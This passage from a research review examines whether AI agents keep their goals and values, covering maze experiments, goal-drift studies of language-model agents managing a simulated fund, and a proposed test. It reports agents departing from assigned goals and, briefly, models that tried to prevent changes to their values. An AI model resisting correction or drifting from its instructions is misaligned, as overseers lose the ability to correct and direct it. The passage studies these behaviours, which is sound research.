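For two options, this has the same form as Lang's rule for combining bids, with every value's activation held constant. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. So these agents seem to have had a fairly stable ranking, unlike a person whose priorities change between the office and the bakery. However, the mazes contained little besides the two objects, so not much could have activated different values on different occasions.

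The agent kept its values from the first stage after the second, even when the second goal lacked the features it had learned to value. When the two goals shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value that feature more, and it valued the new shape much less than it otherwise would have. This somewhat supports Turner's expectation that a value present at many rewards will keep its influence. It doesn't settle his disagreement with Lang, who worried about cases where a new, specialised value does better than the old one, because here the old and new features belonged to the same object and the agent had nothing to gain from relying on the new one.

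Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history using only a few variables. It predicted them well, even for kinds of training it had not been fitted to. At least in mazes, past rewards shape values regularly enough for people to predict them. It is unknown whether this is also true of values about distant outcomes, because every run ended within 200 steps.

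### Keeping to an instruction under pressure

Experiments on language-model agents involve much longer tasks. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its assigned goal over time. Each agent managed a simulated investment fund, with standing instructions either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. The available shares fell into two groups, so buying shares that served one goal meant neglecting the other.

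Each step of the simulation was a trading quarter. The agent received news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, though none directly told it to change. The researchers calculated drift as the share of the budget that the agent put into the right companies without this pressure, minus the share under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the drift was 0.2.

All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. The agents drifted much less when the instructions added that this was their one and only goal.

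Emissions affect more people over a longer time than a fund's profits do, but the experiment doesn't show that this wider reach made the emissions goal harder to dislodge, because the two goals also differ in other ways. The researchers couldn't tell whether the messages about emissions were more persuasive or the models already preferred that goal. They noticed that messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which developers train models to value. An email about pollution might therefore trigger a concern about harm that the model learned in training, which would then compete with its instructions. If so, this is the closest the experiment came to testing a learned value.

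In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet performed well even when the first phase lasted 64 quarters and produced over 90,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). In 240 runs, it never measurably drifted in what it bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Agents generally drifted more by failing to sell their old shares than by buying the wrong new ones.

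### What predicts drift

Arike and colleagues tested whether agents drift because they lose track of an instruction as the text after it gets longer. When they replaced the first phase with filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. They then replaced the agent's own replies with nonsense sentences, and the more of these there were, the more the agents drifted. They suggest that agents continue whatever pattern of behaviour appears in their transcript, though most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant.

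This complicates the idea that a goal stays active simply because it is written down. The agent could read the instruction in the transcript at every step, but if the explanation is right, a long record of doing something else can outweigh it. In shard theory's terms, the agent's recent behaviour is also part of its mental context, and may activate habits that compete with the goal.

More capable models didn't always keep to their goals better. When the instructions simply told agents to maximise profits, the two more capable models had drift scores above 0.9, while the other two scored between 0.5 and 0.6. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of those two more capable models, did best when the agents had to switch goals. These results are a reason not to assume that a more capable agent will keep to its goal in every setting. They don't refute the argument that planning capacity favours distant aims,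 because the experiment didn't measure how far ahead the models could plan.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 families. With more explicit instructions, these models hardly drifted in 30 quarters of pressure towards emissions. The researchers then gave them a transcript in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and let them manage the fund for the next ten. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift. Models that reasoned before acting resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

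In another test, models took over after GPT-4o mini had pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters, and only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the assigned goal. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but left the old investments in place. Someone who counted only their purchases would therefore think the assigned goal was in control, despite the holdings left over from the temporary one.

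Menon and colleagues also tested whether a goal could outlast its instruction. After a model had pursued profits for 15 quarters, they changed the goal in its original instructions to low emissions and left the rest of the transcript unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The instruction to do so was gone, but the record of their earlier decisions remained and may have kept them on that course, much as the malaria campaigner's contracts and calendar could keep her project going after she stopped caring about it.

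The researchers also tested whether models that reliably put their standing instructions above a user's requests drifted less, but this predicted drift poorly. Qwen3-235B followed its standing instructions fairly well when a user's request directly conflicted with them, yet it often drifted. The Gemini models usually followed the user but coped well with the rewritten instructions. The setting also mattered. Most models recovered from an inherited transcript when the task was to order patients in a hospital emergency department, perhaps because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

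The newest of these models date from 2025, so their successors may do better. Menon and colleagues also cite a different kind of long task from that year, in which Backlund and Petersson had agents run a simulated vending-machine business. Even capable models sometimes failed catastrophically over long runs. None of these studies shows how well an agent would return to a goal after losing its transcript. Agents in both drift experiments kept their own transcripts, and agents in the handovers inherited another agent's.

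### An instruction is not a learned value

Arike and colleagues point out that they tested only goals given in a prompt, not goals that a model acquired in training. This matters for shard theory because following instructions is presumably a learned value, but each instruction gives it only a temporary target. A drift experiment therefore tests whether a model that has learned to follow instructions in general keeps following a particular one. An agent could do this perfectly and still not care about emissions once the task was over.

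There is some evidence that language models have longer-lasting values of their own. Arike and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who found that models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being prompted to. An agent would have a reason to do this if it cared about outcomes after its training. But the finding doesn't show how often such a value is active, or whether it would outweigh values with nearer aims during ordinary work.

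In an online exchange about whether future AI systems would be dangerous, Turner asked how anyone knows that an AI system will have internal representations of goals that link up across contexts, so that it reliably pursues the same goals over time. In the drift experiments, the instruction in the transcript provides this link. Turner expects dangerous agency to come from structures like this, built around a model, rather than from a hidden goal that persists inside it.

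His critic replied that people can't know which view is right until they have studied a generally intelligent AI system or have a formal theory of how one would think. Until then, the critic argued, both sides are generalising from people or language models, which may not be good guides. That is a fair criticism of the existing evidence, but researchers can still use smaller agents to test whether the proposed mechanisms work at all.

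### Why it is hard to find a goal by looking for it

One way to answer Turner's question would be to find a goal inside a network and follow it from one situation to the next. Rajcic and Søgaard, who doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, give two reasons why this is difficult. First, different networks may implement the same goal in very different ways. Second, part of what makes something a goal may lie outside the agent, as when a mouse looks for cheese but represents it only as something yellow.

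In a small test, they also trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two tasks, then tested whether another program could tell from each network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. However, goals are especially hard to read from raw weights. Mini and colleagues found the cheese channels by watching the network's activity as the cheese moved, then checked them by editing that activity. This worked partly because they already knew which goal to look for. Someone searching for an unknown concern about the distant future wouldn't have that advantage.

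An agent might also pursue a distant outcome without representing it. Rajcic and Søgaard cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that mice track their progress through a task. Rajcic and Søgaard interpret this to mean that the mice don't need an explicit representation of the goal at the end. An AI agent could work similarly. If it did, researchers who found no representation of a goal in it could not conclude that it had no goal.

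Behaviour can be just as hard to interpret. When Menon and colleagues' agents recognised the right goal but didn't sell their old shares, they may have cared too little about the goal or been bad at managing a portfolio. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method from Everitt and colleagues for separating these explanations. Researchers measure what an agent can do in controlled settings, then work out how well it would do at the whole task if it used those abilities fully. If it does worse than that, it isn't fully using its abilities for the goal.

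### An experiment that would separate the positions

None of these experiments varied how distant a learned value's target was while keeping its triggers the same, so they can't show which of the two gives a value more control. Mazes like Brown and Young's might be suitable for such a test, because the researchers could decide exactly what each agent was rewarded for.

Suppose an agent moves through a building with ten kinds of room, which have different coloured walls. It can eat berries for an immediate reward, or plant a seed and get a reward when the tree bears fruit. The researchers train four groups of agents, which differ in two ways:

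- Target scope: the tree bears fruit after either 5 steps or 500.
- Breadth of activation: in training, seeds are available in either nine of the ten kinds of room or only one.

Every group should get the same number of rewards from fruit, or the agents with slow trees would get less practice. While a tree grows, the agent should wait in a plain corridor. Otherwise, agents with slow trees would pass through more kinds of room before each reward, and their value might acquire more triggers just because its target was more distant. For half the agents, the researchers should swap the pictures of seeds and berries, since Brown and Young found that some shapes and colours affect learning more than others.

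Before the main test, the researchers would check that training had produced the intended values. They could offer each agent only seeds, in every kind of room, and see where it plants them. They could also show the agent that seeds no longer grow in a certain soil. If it kept planting there, it would have learned to value planting for its own sake, which is a near value.

For the main test, berries and seeds are available in every room. The researchers set the agent's planner to look 5, 50 or 500 steps ahead, and give it some short tasks and some long ones. They compare each agent with similar agents that never learned to value fruit, recording both how often it plants and how much fruit results. The agents with slow trees and only one kind of triggering room matter most, because the positions make different predictions about them:

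| Change | If planning capacity decides | If triggers decide | If plans keep themselves active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner looks further ahead | More planting in every kind of room | More planting only in the triggering room | More planting elsewhere too, but only after a visit to the triggering room |
| The agent loses its memory at every door | Little difference | Little difference | Planting outside the triggering room stops |

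With ten agents for each combination of group and pictures, the experiment would need 80 agents, fewer than Brown and Young trained. The results might well be mixed. For example, planting could spread beyond the triggering room but fade after a few rooms, in which case the researchers could measure how long a plan lasts.

The main difficulty is designing the planner without settling the question in advance. If the researchers build one that scores every plan against every value, they guarantee that triggers don't matter, and if it uses only the active values, they assume that triggers do matter. They would need to let training determine which values the planner uses, or use a network that learns to plan by itself, though it would then be harder to control how far ahead it plans.

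The same design could work for language models, with further training in place of the rewards for fruit. Developers would have to train the model to care about some distant outcome, vary the situations in which that concern earned reward, and then give the model long tasks whose instructions never mention the concern. They would also have to delete the transcript between sessions, because if the model could read about the concern in its own notes, the experiment would be testing a written goal again.
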